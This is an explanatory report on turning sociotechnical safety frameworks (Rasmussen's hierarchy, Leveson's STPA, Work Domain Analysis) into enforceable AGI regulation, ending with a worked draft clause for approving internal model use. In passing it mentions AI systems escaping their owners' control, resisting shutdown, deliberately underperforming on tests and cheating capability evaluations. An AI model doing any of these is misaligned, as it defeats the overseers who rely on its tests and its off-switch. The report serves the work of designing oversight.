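# Turning society-wide control frameworks for AGI risk into enforceable regulation

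## Sociotechnical systems and the idea of society-wide controls on AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Researchers who worry about its risks mostly work on either value alignment, which means building AI systems that reliably act in people's interest, or governance, the laws and institutions that constrain whoever develops or uses AI. A smaller group thinks that both are necessary but not enough. They think society has to control risk from AGI roughly as it controls risk from people, with controls in companies, regulators, infrastructure and everyday institutions as well as in the AI model. The hard practical question is whether anyone can turn that idea into law, with duties that an inspector can check and a regulator can enforce. The idea comes from the study of industrial accidents, and most of its vocabulary is older than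 modern AI.

### Road safety as an example

A car lets a driver get to work, but it also lets a driver kill someone. Each of these possible actions is an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object lets an agent do. An agent is whatever makes decisions and starts actions, and a constraint is anything that limits what an agent can do. Some constraints on drivers are physical, like a crash barrier. Others are legal, like a speed limit or the need for a licence, or social, like the shame most people would feel about driving drunk. Each of these constraints sometimes fails. Together they provide what engineers call defence in depth, and they work tolerably well because a serious crash usually requires several of them to fail at once.

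A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations and technology acting together, so its safety depends on their interaction as well as on each part. Drivers, cars, roads, police, carmakers and the transport ministry form one such system. A control structure is a map of who constrains whom in the system, by what actions, and what information, called feedback, comes back.

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics of the 1950s, and they apply to thermostats and government ministries alike. A ministry that sets speed limits to keep deaths down, for example, needs a goal, some power over how people drive, a working idea of how drivers respond to a limit, and crash figures that show what happened after it acted. Without the crash figures, the ministry can keep issuing rules, but nobody can tell whether it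 controls anything.

### Rasmussen's hierarchy

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) places everyone who affects the safety of a dangerous process in one hierarchy. It runs from government at the top, through regulators and industry associations, to the company, its management, its staff and finally the work itself. Laws, regulations, company policy, plans and actions pass down. Observations, work logs, reviews of operations, incident reports and accident analyses pass up, and public opinion puts pressure on the government from outside. Each level has to interpret what it receives and add local detail, because legislators don't know the equipment in a particular plant.

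Rasmussen came to this picture through work at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where the research group began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led the group to study the operators, then the people who prepared the operators' work, and eventually managers and lawmakers. Each of these levels had its own academic discipline, and few people studied how the levels affected one another. Technology also changes faster than management, and management faster than law. Rasmussen noted that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

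The more original part of the paper is its account of how such a hierarchy decays. Written instructions never settle everything, so people keep adjusting how they work. Workers look for less effort and managers press for lower cost. Both are usually being sensible, but both pressures move work towards the edge of safe operation. Strict obedience is no remedy, because following every rule disrupts work so much that civil servants can use it as a form of strike. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies routinely overloaded, passenger managers let too many people aboard, and operations managers added time pressure and moved the ship to a harbour where the crew had to change its docking procedure. Each group was trying to do an ordinary job cheaply, and none could see the whole system.

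Rasmussen's argument about layered defences complicates plans to make AGI safe by adding more layers. When several defences back each other up, a breach of one has no visible effect, so nobody notices it and people learn to live with it. Under steady cost pressure, Rasmussen argued, the defences are likely to degenerate together. He preferred to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly and make them visible to the people working near them, rather than widen safety margins, which tend to disappear under the same pressure that made them necessary.

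A map of a road accident illustrates the method. A truck carrying oil left a narrow road in snow, its tank ruptured, and the oil ran into a drinking-water supply. An ordinary investigation might stop at the driver's speed, but the map also includes the driver's planning, the transport schedule and the competition behind it, the budget for road maintenance, the rules on which roads dangerous goods may use, the design rules for tanks, and national transport policy. Somebody could have decided each of these differently, which makes the approach attractive for regulation, but the map does not settle which of these decision-makers the law should bind.

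### Leveson's model of accidents

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adopted the upper levels of this hierarchy and extended the same reasoning down to the design of the machine. Leveson objected to the habit of explaining accidents as chains of events. In 1995 an American Airlines jet turned towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon, when the computer required the beacon's full name. Leveson lists seven explanations of that keystroke, including a skipped check by the crew, a mismatch between the paper chart and the computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. All seven fit the facts, so choosing one mostly reflects a preference about whom to blame.

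The basic unit in Leveson's alternative is the constraint. Accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces the safety constraints on a system's design, development or operation. For example, suppose software controls both the catalyst and the cooling water in a chemical reactor. To be safe, it must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. A program without that rule can cause an accident even if no component breaks and the program does exactly what its programmers intended.

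The same reasoning covers organisations. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket joint did not hold back hot gas. Containing the gas was a physical constraint that the design did not enforce. NASA also had feedback from seals that had eroded on earlier flights and from engineers who had voiced concern about cold weather. The pre-launch reviews should have acted on these warnings but did not. Leveson considers the flawed launch decision as much a part of the accident as the seal failure.

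*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) traces a newer case, the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, all the way up to the regulator. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and produced gas. A protective device then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which trapped the gas inside. The safety equipment was working as designed, but the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could handle, and the vessels burst.

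Higher up the hierarchy, nobody had repeated the original tests after the catalyst's composition changed. Managers had assigned operators who lacked the qualifications required by the plant's own safety report, and operators without the necessary experience had written the restart instructions. The Dutch regulators, short of resources, mainly checked that the company had documented the right procedures and made a few spot checks on their use. They missed or tolerated Shell's departures from its own safety management system. The upper levels of the hierarchy and the paperwork were in place, but too little information reached those levels for them to control the plant.

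Cases like these make the model persuasive, but they are limited evidence because they are reconstructions, and with hindsight an analyst can nearly always find a missing constraint. Leveson herself writes that scientific evaluations of the tools based on the model are only beginning.

### Human factors researchers turn to AGI

Most of the people who applied this way of thinking to AGI came from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and within organisations. They had little earlier research to build on. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases in August 2020 and found 136 articles. After removing duplicates, screening the rest and following up bibliographies, they had 16 that met their criteria. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of modelling, two examined existing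 risk management or legal standards, and one was a survey. Only three specified what the AGI would do.

The risks in those articles fell into six groups:

- an AGI removing itself from its owners' control
- unsafe goals, whether given or self-developed
- unsafe development
- poor ethics and values
- inadequate management
- threats to human existence

The suggested controls varied, and included confining an AI so that it can only answer questions, review boards for risky research, international regulation and a tax on AGI. The review is an incomplete account of what people had thought by 2020, because McLean and colleagues left out books, conference papers and preprints, where much work on AI safety appears. It does fairly show how little peer-reviewed journals had published on controlling AGI in any particular setting.

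Two years later, ten human factors researchers, including McLean and lead author Paul Salmon of the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, considered what their discipline could offer. Each separately answered three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which human factors concepts matter most, and how the discipline can help make AGI safe, ethical and usable. The guideline was 500 words in total, but Salmon did not enforce it. The paper prints the answers in full, with only minor corrections. It is a collection of expert opinions from one discipline, so its finding that AGI projects need more human factors experts is unsurprising.

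Nancy Cooke wrote that people and AI are intelligent in different ways, that AGI is not possible, and that effort should go into narrow systems that do dull, dirty or dangerous work. Missy Cummings worried less about a future AGI than about people who trust present systems too much, like the Tesla owners who climb into the back seat while the car drives. Chris Baber doubted that anyone can state human values clearly enough to align a machine with them. The paper's summary nonetheless reports a clear consensus that AGI could pose a significant threat to human health and wellbeing, which is hard to reconcile with Cooke's answer in particular. The chatbots of early 2023 also influenced several of the judgements about how near AGI was, and those judgements are now more dated than the rest.

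The answers also differed on society-wide control. Salmon wanted new laws, standards, codes of practice and certification for AGI, along with new training, supervision and emergency procedures inside organisations. This is close to Rasmussen's hierarchy with an AGI at the bottom. Tony Carden called value alignment and legal constraints on owners essential but insufficient, and asked for an effort across many sciences and institutions. McLean suspected that hierarchical methods, including Leveson's, may not suit future systems that look more like networks. Peter Hancock was even more pessimistic, noting that professional standards take years to form. Hancock thought an AGI working to shed its limits would most likely succeed, and far too fast for people to follow. If Hancock is right about speed, controls that depend on a human reading a report and responding will come too late, and only constraints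 already in place when the AGI acts will be useful.

### The argument of "Controlling AGI Risk"

The broadest version of the idea is *Controlling AGI Risk*, a forum post by the user teasea on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. It opens with "A theory of AGI safety based on constraints and affordances", and teasea called it a "proto-idea". The post dates from about March 2024, since a commenter describes as "recent" an essay published on 14 March, habryka (2024), *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*

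The argument starts from the claim that benefit and harm in a sociotechnical system have the same source, which is agents making use of objects. Its example is an office chair, which people can sit on or drop off a roof. Societies deal with harmful uses by constraining the object, the agent or the contact between them. They can bolt the chair to the floor, for instance, or rely on the general view that dropping chairs on people is wrong.

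The author argues that humans have until now been the only agents in these systems, so the controls societies have built up over a long time work on human attributes: people fear prison, want money, care what others think and cannot walk through walls. AGI systems will also be agents, and they will be everywhere, but they will have different attributes. The threat of a fine or of disgrace may not deter them. Existing controls will therefore be inadequate, and society needs a whole new layer that mirrors and supports the old one while allowing for what AI is like. Any agent needs some way to take in information and some way to act, and constraints can be placed on each of those channels. The author concludes that every element of the sociotechnical system should be treated as a possible place to control AGI risk.

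The inference from "AI has different attributes" to "existing controls will be inadequate" holds better for some controls than for others. Criminal punishment depends on the offender disliking prison. A locked valve or a bank's limit on transfer size works without any such motive, at least until an AI finds a way around it that a human would not have found. A fine can also still work on the company that runs the AI, even if it has no effect on the AI itself. The argument is therefore a good reason to check whether each existing control works only on humans, but it does not show that all of them fail or that the new layer of controls must cover the whole of society.

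The post also gives no order of priority. The author concedes that redesigning every tool and technology so that AI cannot misuse it is not currently practical or affordable, and hopes that a wide enough search will find enough defences in time. Someone must then decide which elements to change first and who has to change them, and one reader complained that the post left the concrete work to other people.

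## The objection that the frameworks name no interventions

A commenter called Carl objected that *Controlling AGI Risk* amounted to "Someone will have to do something," and asked what that something was. The post is concrete only in a few sentences about an office chair, and its definitions and axioms imitate a mathematical proof without its strict logic. Carl still thought the idea of an all-of-society response was potentially important and hoped to see it developed. The author thanked Carl and promised a follow-up with more examples of controls for the wider system. As of August 2026 the thread had no link to one, so it probably never appeared.

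Another commenter, Nathan, thought that value alignment and governance do not cover all the existing work, and added two tasks. In operator alignment, the goal is to get an AI to follow the intention behind its operators' instructions. In control, in Nathan's sense, the goal is to keep the operators in charge of an AI even if it turns out badly. This includes testing new models in isolation, keeping the ability to shut them down, and preventing thieves or the model itself from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

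Nathan offered this as a minor correction, but it makes Carl's objection more serious because different people do these four tasks. A legislature cannot train a model to follow instructions, and a security engineer cannot make a company pay for the harm it causes. A call to control AGI risk throughout society covers all four tasks without specifying who should do each one.

### Whether existing controls really fail

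The post's conclusion that existing controls will be inadequate needs at least two further premises. It must also be true that penalties won't work on AI systems and that they won't work on the people and companies that build and run those systems.

Legal scholars disagree about the first premise. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. Programming them to care could make matters worse, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm because they are bad at a task, and that incentives are the wrong remedy for this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues instead that an agent pursuing a goal will respond to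 legal consequences if they help or hinder the goal and the agent learns of them.

The first premise is plausible for some agents and doubtful for others, so these positions are closer than they look. An agent instructed to maximise a shop's profit has a reason to avoid fines on the shop, even if it doesn't want money for itself, but an agent instructed to finish a piece of software may have no such reason. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found in *Guardrails Between Agents* that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them, but the researchers were testing a protocol they had designed, and all the agents in their simulated town ran on one company's models.

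The post gives almost no support for the second premise. Companies still have money, licences and reputations to lose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a March 2026 primer for lawmakers, points out that a lawsuit compensates victims after the harm, but the threat of one gives companies a reason to prevent it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a better argument for the second premise than the post does. An AI agent acts at machine speed, in many copies at once. The responsible person becomes liable only after the act and cannot supervise each act as it happens. This is true, but a company can respond to the threat of liability without supervising every act. It can decide beforehand what the agent may access, which jobs it may do and whether to use it at all, much as a haulage firm chooses its drivers, schedules and tyres without steering the trucks itself.

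The threat of punishment nonetheless works badly in some situations. The Institute for Law & AI lists harms that nobody can reverse, harms that happen too quickly for a remedy to help, and culprits whom courts cannot reach, such as foreign adversaries and autonomous AI systems. A catastrophe might also cost far more than the company responsible could pay, which weakens the threat. These are good reasons to want some controls that operate before harm occurs.

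### The case for a map without recommendations

In his complaint, Carl assumes that a general framework should end with a list of interventions. One can reply that somebody has to set out the places where society could control AI before anyone can sensibly choose among them.

Recent American legislation suggests that this work is useful. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The press tends to call all of it "AI legislation". Journalists describe both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI laws, although the first deals with bias in automated decisions and the second with catastrophic risk from the most capable models. A legislator could easily conclude from this coverage that one big AI bill would address all of these problems.

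The institute's primer tries to prevent this by sorting the harms and listing seven kinds of actor whom a law could target: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that put AI into applications, supporting platforms, and end users. It deliberately recommends no policy. One of its examples is an AI that produces convincing but false medical advice that someone relies on. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the business offering it could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. The usual legal principle is to hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Reasonable people will disagree about who that is, but the primer's list at least identifies the candidates.

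An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that policymakers begin with a map of the sociotechnical system, and it carries one example all the way to particular tasks. The harm in question is sexual images of real people that someone makes or shares without their consent. The essay's proposals and examples include:

- Compilers of training data are probably better placed than AI developers to remove such images, because they control what goes into a dataset and one clean-up serves every model trained on it.
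- Organisations that work with victims can help to identify the images, because they have the expertise and no commercial interest in the answer.
- AI developers can test their models and filter what they produce.
- Payment companies can limit their services to businesses that trade in the images.
- Under the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, online platforms must have a process for removing the images when a victim notifies them.

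The last item is already close to an enforceable rule because it specifies who must act, what event triggers the duty and, fairly clearly, what they must do.

This example works because it starts from a single harm, so most of society can be ruled out as irrelevant. *Controlling AGI Risk* starts from every element of society and any harm an AGI might do, which gives a reader no basis for ruling anything out. The images are also an easier case because the harm is familiar and victims can report it. An AGI catastrophe has not happened, so anyone mapping one has to start from scenarios that experts disagree about.

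A longer list of possible controls would not have satisfied Carl either. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* extracted 831 controls from 13 documents. Lawmakers still need to decide which of them a particular company must carry out, and how others can check whether it has.

### The same gap in companies' safety plans

The objection matters mainly because it applies to more than a forum post. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have left similar gaps in their own documents. Several of them publish a safety plan explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and some laws now require one.

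In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined what such documents reveal about who is in charge. They used a method for finding gaps in a system's design while it is still a concept. The method starts from a "concept of operations", an engineer's description of who controls what and how they find out whether it worked. AI companies do not publish one, so the researchers wrote one for an imaginary, generic developer, using safety plans and reports from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as the law in California and the EU. They focused on internal use, meaning a company's use of its own models, often before public release.

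They then broke the description into control loops, in which a controller (a person, a team or a machine) acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. For each loop, the researchers recorded the controller, the action, the process and the feedback, and wrote "absent" for any that were missing from the public documents.

The result was a table of 21 rows and about 50 points about whether the published arrangements were complete and consistent. Four governance actions had no named executor:

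- maintaining the policy on which sensitive company resources a model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and producing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work elsewhere, if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The researchers also found an imbalance in the power to decide how widely staff use a model. An executive safety officer can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but the public record doesn't identify anyone responsible for cutting that use back. The imbalance is slightly smaller in the researchers' own table, where the same officer also takes general decisions about scaling, including restrictions on deployment. Even so, nobody clearly has the more urgent power to pull back a model that people are already using.

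Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have internal owners for all four jobs without disclosing them. The developer in the study is a composite, so the findings do not show which company left which gap. The researchers also accept that other analysts might draw the control structure differently. They used a language model to help read the material and check the findings, and reviewed its output by hand.

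A company can act only through its people and machines, so if outsiders cannot find out who has the authority to pause a model, they cannot check beforehand whether anyone has it, and may learn the answer during an emergency. This matters even though SB 53 makes the company responsible for risk assessments and incident reports, and a court can penalise a company without knowing which employee should have acted. Writing down who should do a job is not enough, as the unqualified operators at Moerdijk show, but the plant's written requirement gave investigators something to compare with what the managers had done.

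### Seven elements of a duty

The forum post and the safety plans both assign too few duties. An enforceable rule needs seven elements: a duty-holder, a trigger, a required act, evidence, a checker, a deadline and a consequence. This checklist is this report's own, and no court or regulator uses it as a test, but most of its elements predate it.

Four of them resemble parts of the "institutional grammar" that social scientists use to break rules into components. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for doing this, uses the example that drivers must stop at the line when the traffic light is red. The drivers are the actor, stopping is the action and the red light is the condition. Another component, the "or else", is the consequence of disobeying. It is optional in the grammar because many everyday rules have no stated penalty, but a regulator needs it to enforce a duty.

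The grammar has no separate element for proof of compliance. The Institute for Law & AI fills this gap with three questions for judging whether a rule is enforceable: whether compliance is observable, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. Specifying the evidence and a checker addresses the first two. The deadline comes from safety engineering, where taking the right action too late is itself classed as an unsafe action.

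Each element corresponds to part of a control loop:

| Element | Question it answers | Part of the control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Who must act? | The controller |
| Trigger | What starts the duty? | The state of the process that calls for action |
| Required act | What must the duty-holder do? | The control action |
| Evidence | What record shows what happened? | Feedback |
| Checker | Who examines the record? | A higher controller, which receives the feedback |
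| Deadline | By when? | The longest delay that still leaves the action useful |
| Consequence | What follows a failure? | The higher controller's action on the duty-holder |

A company controls its AI in an inner loop, and a regulator controls the company in an outer loop. The regulator needs evidence from the inner loop. If that evidence never leaves the company, the regulator is like a transport ministry without crash figures.

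Take the rule "AI systems should be overseen", which hardly anyone would oppose. It names no duty-holder, so the job could fall to the developer, the business using the system, an individual employee or a government agency. It also has no trigger. Under the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a rule with no stated condition applies "under all conditions", so this one would cover a spam filter as much as an AGI. "Overseen" could mean approving each action in advance, reading a sample of records afterwards, or being able to turn the system off. The rule also doesn't specify what evidence is required, who checks it, when the oversight must happen, or what follows if it doesn't. A company could have an intern check a dashboard once a month and sincerely claim to be complying.

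Legislation can have this problem too. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) objects that the EU's rules leave standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is. It cites an earlier warning that keeping a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell", in which someone is present but has no real influence on what the system does.

A fuller version of the rule might require a developer to give a named officer the power to suspend an AI agent, and to rehearse a suspension, before letting the agent change important software without human approval of each change. The developer would have to record the rehearsal and send the record to the regulator within ten days. An inspector would examine the record and could order a repeat. If the rehearsal failed or the record did not arrive, the agent would lose its permission to make changes without approval until a rehearsal succeeded.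 This example is invented and the ten days are arbitrary, but a company could tell whether the rule applied to it, and an inspector could tell whether the company had obeyed.

Some useful controls don't need to take this form. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that investment in defensive technology, technical standards or government purchasing may sometimes do more than regulation. A programme that pays for better cybersecurity can reduce risk without putting a duty on the people it protects. Precise rules also go out of date, which is a serious problem if regulators still need anything like the six to ten years that Rasmussen reported.

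A bad rule can also have all seven elements. For example, a law could fine developers who fail to file a pointless form every week. Even the invented rule about suspension has a weakness, because a successful rehearsal shows that the officer can stop the agent but is poor evidence that the officer would do so when the agent was making the company a lot of money.

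## Deriving requirements from a model of who controls what

The invented rule about suspending an AI agent has all seven elements, but nothing explains why a law should impose this rule rather than others. Safety engineers have methods for making this choice. They start with a description of who controls what and derive from it a list of what must or must not happen. Anyone who doubts an item can trace it back to the harm it is meant to prevent.

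Two of these methods suit AGI regulation. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's accident model, to find the ways each individual decision could lead to harm. They use Work Domain Analysis to check whether a whole system, such as a set of regulations, has the means to achieve its purpose.

### The four steps of STPA

Analysts begin by naming losses and hazards. A loss is any harm that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, give the example of a plane that comes too close to another object, which is a hazard even if they don't collide. The distinction is useful to lawmakers because no law can prevent surrounding conditions such as bad weather, but somebody can usually control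 the hazard. Analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint that rules it out, in this case that planes must keep a safe distance from other objects.

The next step is to draw the control structure. Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that "control" in STPA covers any constraint on a person, a process or a machine, whereas AI researchers often use the word only for safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to cause harm.

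The analysts then take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- the controller does not take the action when it is needed
- the controller takes it when it does harm, or takes it in the wrong form
- the controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the controller keeps it up for too long or stops too soon

For example, a flight crew might fail to brake manually during a landing when the automatic brakes are too weak. The last step is to work out why this could happen. One possible cause is that the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working, which gives the controllers a false picture of what the plane is doing. The analysts can then write constraints to prevent the unsafe action and address its causes.

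In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent with AI, because a model can act much faster than the person controlling it.

Engineers already use STPA in aviation, carmaking, rail and defence. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been caught at the design stage. This is encouraging for such a small effort, though the judgement was made in hindsight.

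AI companies had not adopted anything similar when Mylius read their safety plans in 2025. The plans mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of looking for hazards. If a hazard is missing from such a plan, an outsider cannot tell whether the company dismissed it or never thought of it.

### A worked example, from hazard to legal clause

Suppose a company has trained a new model and started letting its staff use it. The loss to prevent is serious harm to people outside the company, for instance if the model breaks into a hospital's computers while pursuing an unrelated task. The hazard is that the company's safeguards do not match the model's capability. Engineers may have designed them for last year's model, which could not write working attack software, while the new one can. This mismatch could last for months without any visible sign.

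Restating the hazard as a requirement gives roughly the constraint Carlucci and colleagues wrote for their hypothetical developer, that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. This would be nearly useless as a law because it doesn't specify who must achieve that result, what evidence they must provide, who checks it, or what happens if they fail. Nobody knows a model's actual capabilities either, only how well it did on the tests someone thought to run.

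The control structure shows where to look for firmer requirements. In an imaginary AI company, the chief executive appoints a safety officer, who decides whether to approve each model for internal use. Engineers then give staff access to approved models and run the safeguards, such as limits on which computers a model can reach and software that monitors its actions. The officer receives test results before the decision and monitoring logs after it. A regulator oversees the company but sees only what the company sends or what inspectors find.

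The control action to examine is the officer's approval of internal use. The four kinds of unsafe action give four constraints:

| Kind | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The officer makes no decision, and staff use the model anyway | Engineers treat an updated version as the one that the officer approved earlier | The company's computers must block staff use of any version that lacks an approval |
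| Wrong | The officer approves a model that is too capable for its safeguards | Tests understate what the model can do | The officer must not approve a version unless tests of that version show that the safeguards are strong enough |
| Mistimed | The officer approves the model before its safeguards are working | A rival's new product puts pressure on the company to start at once | An approval must not take effect until engineers have installed the safeguards and tried them out |
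| Wrong duration | The approval stays in force after conditions have changed | Months without an incident persuade managers to loosen the safeguards | An approval must end on a fixed date, or sooner if the model gains new access or its safeguards become weaker |

A missing approval is normally safe, and becomes dangerous only if staff can use the model without it. The constraint therefore applies to the company's computers, not the officer. The advantage is that a block on the computers still works when the officer is busy or on holiday.

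Barrett and colleagues describe two ways a company could underestimate a model and wrongly approve it. New abilities may emerge that nobody tested for, or the model may deliberately do badly on the tests (sandbagging). A company can also make a mistake by relying on evidence about a different system. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that when Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. The constraint therefore requires tests of the same version that staff will use.

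Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents describe temporary approval before a full audit. That approval may be reasonable if the safeguards are already running, but reckless if the company plans to add them later.

The constraint on duration also means that an approval lapses if nobody acts. Barrett and colleagues warn that companies may relax safeguards after a quiet period that was only due to luck, or refuse to take a system offline because they have come to depend on it. When approvals expire, someone has to produce fresh evidence to keep using the model, so ending its use doesn't depend on someone being brave enough to withdraw the approval.

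A draft clause based on these constraints could read as follows:

> (1) A frontier developer must not let its staff use a new or changed model, except to test it, until its safety officer has approved that version in writing. The developer's computers must block all use except testing of any version without a current approval. (2) The officer may approve a version only if the safeguards can contain it, as shown by tests of that version with the tools and access it will have and by a trial of the working safeguards. (3) An approval ends after 90 days, or immediately if the developer gives the model new tools or access or weakens its safeguards. (4) The developer must record the tests, the trial and the officer's reasons, and send this record to the regulator within three days of each approval. (5) The regulator must examine the record within 14 days. It may inspect the developer's computers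 and repeat the tests. (6) If the developer breaks this clause, or the record does not justify the approval, the regulator must order the developer to stop using the model until it has a valid approval, and may fine the developer.

The duty-holder is the developer, and the trigger is its wish to let staff use a new or changed model. The required act is to test the model and the safeguards and get the officer's approval. The evidence is the record, which the developer has three days to send, and the checker is the regulator. The consequence is a stop order and perhaps a fine. A legislature could also require a government body to give the approval, but that law would be much more intrusive.

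Only the first three paragraphs of the clause follow from the table. The rest comes from the outer loop, in which the regulator controls the company. An analyst should examine that loop in the same way. The regulator might never issue a stop order, like the Dutch inspectors who mainly checked that Shell had the right documents. It might also stop a model that the company was using to defend its own network, issue the order too late, or lift it too soon.

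The regulator's check comes late, which is a weakness of this draft. Staff could use a model for 17 days before the regulator finished reading about it, and an agent working at machine speed could do damage on the first afternoon. The check can catch a careless officer and deter others from carelessness, but only the block on the computers and the trial of the safeguards can prevent harm that early.

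The method leaves other choices open, including the 90-day figure and the size of the fine. The most difficult words in the clause are "can contain it", because they depend on tests that a capable model might recognise and cheat. The safety officer is also an employee whom the chief executive can dismiss. A lawmaker could protect the officer's job or give the decision to an outsider, and would then have to repeat the analysis with that person in the control structure.

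### Work Domain Analysis and outdoor activities

A well-drafted clause can still fail if the regulator employs nobody who understands the test results. Work Domain Analysis is better at finding this kind of problem. Analysts describe a system at five levels, from its purposes down to the objects that people use. The right-hand column below illustrates these levels for guided rock climbing.

| Level | What it contains | Illustration |
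|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | What the system is for | Climbers come home uninjured |
| Values and priority measures | How anyone can tell whether it is succeeding | Injuries per thousand days of climbing |
| Purpose-related functions | What has to happen for it to succeed | Keeping incompetent leaders off dangerous climbs |
| Object-related processes | What the available objects make possible | Assessing a leader's skills |
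| Objects | What people have to work with | Assessors, logbooks and written standards |

An analyst can look up a level from any item to see why it exists and down a level to see how the system achieves it. A purpose with no function beneath it is a gap, and so is a function that no object supports.

Tony Carden, one of the ten human factors researchers who answered Salmon's questions about AGI, spent several years applying this method to the regulation of led outdoor activities such as climbing, canoeing and hiking. Regulating these activities has something in common with regulating AI. Risk is part of what the customers want, so the regulator cannot simply forbid it. *Work Domain Analysis of a Regulatory System to Support System Redesign* (Carden, Goode and Salmon, 2018) describes the duty that applies instead in the Australian state of Victoria. Providers there must eliminate or minimise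 risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and someone has to work out what that means in each place, such as on a particular cliff.

The clearest result comes from a study of adventure activity regulations that were new at the time. Carden, Goode and colleagues (2019), in *Sociotechnical systems as a framework for regulatory system design and evaluation*, found that the available functions and objects did not fully support the regulations' stated purpose of ensuring safe activities, so people would lack some of what they needed to achieve it. The researchers could see this from the structure of the system, without waiting for an accident.

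Victoria had too many overlapping schemes. Activity providers there began writing common standards in 2003. Other Australian states used these as a model, although Carden, Salmon and Goode (2017) judged in *Setting the standard* that they had not been developed with systematic rigour. Victoria's education department later reformed its own safety guidelines, and an accreditation scheme for camps and adventure activities followed. Each scheme may have done some good, but Carden (2018) argued in *Structural reform of safety regulation for led outdoor activities* that together they lacked coherence and could confuse the people who planned and led trips.

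To reach this conclusion, the researchers searched the documents and interviewed a varied group of providers, including outdoor education teachers. They used the results to build a model of the whole regulatory system, then held a workshop where providers and representatives of all the main schemes used the model to design reforms. Repeating this for AI would mean bringing together developers, cloud companies, standards bodies and several government agencies, which have much more money at stake than outdoor education teachers do.

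A later study went as far as redesigning a safety standard for Australian adventure activities. Carden, Goode and Salmon (2021), in *Simplifying safety standards*, found four weaknesses in its proposed structure:

- it contained a large number of compliance requirements
- it confused mandatory requirements with optional ones
- it lacked educational material to support the people using it
- it offered no reliable way to measure how well the system was performing

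Standards of this kind easily become bulky. Outdoors Queensland's *Australian Adventure Activity Standard* page lists a core guide to good practice and 12 guides for particular activities, from angling to snorkelling. Carden and colleagues designed an "ideal" structure for the standard they had studied. The people responsible for that standard accepted some key recommendations for implementation but not others.

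Partial adoption shows that people writing a real standard found the analysis useful. This is better evidence than most of these frameworks can offer, but it doesn't show that anyone is safer. Carden (2019), in *Regulating safety in adventure activities*, concedes that there is little evidence on whether any one mechanism, such as licensing, accreditation or guidelines, works better than the others. This will be even harder to settle for AGI catastrophes than for outdoor activities, where accidents happen regularly and can be counted.

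The fourth weakness in the list, the lack of a way to measure a standard's performance, is the most worrying for AI law because the standard may look fine for years even if it isn't working. Having too many requirements is easier to notice, since it annoys everyone who uses the standard and someone will probably complain.

### An imagined combat aircraft run by an AGI

Salmon's group has also used Work Domain Analysis to study a hypothetical system. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) looked for ways an uncrewed combat aircraft system run by an AGI could go wrong. In one technique, analysts build a Work Domain Analysis and suppose that the items in it fail. In a related technique, they map how tasks, people, machines and information depend on each other, then suppose that those links break.

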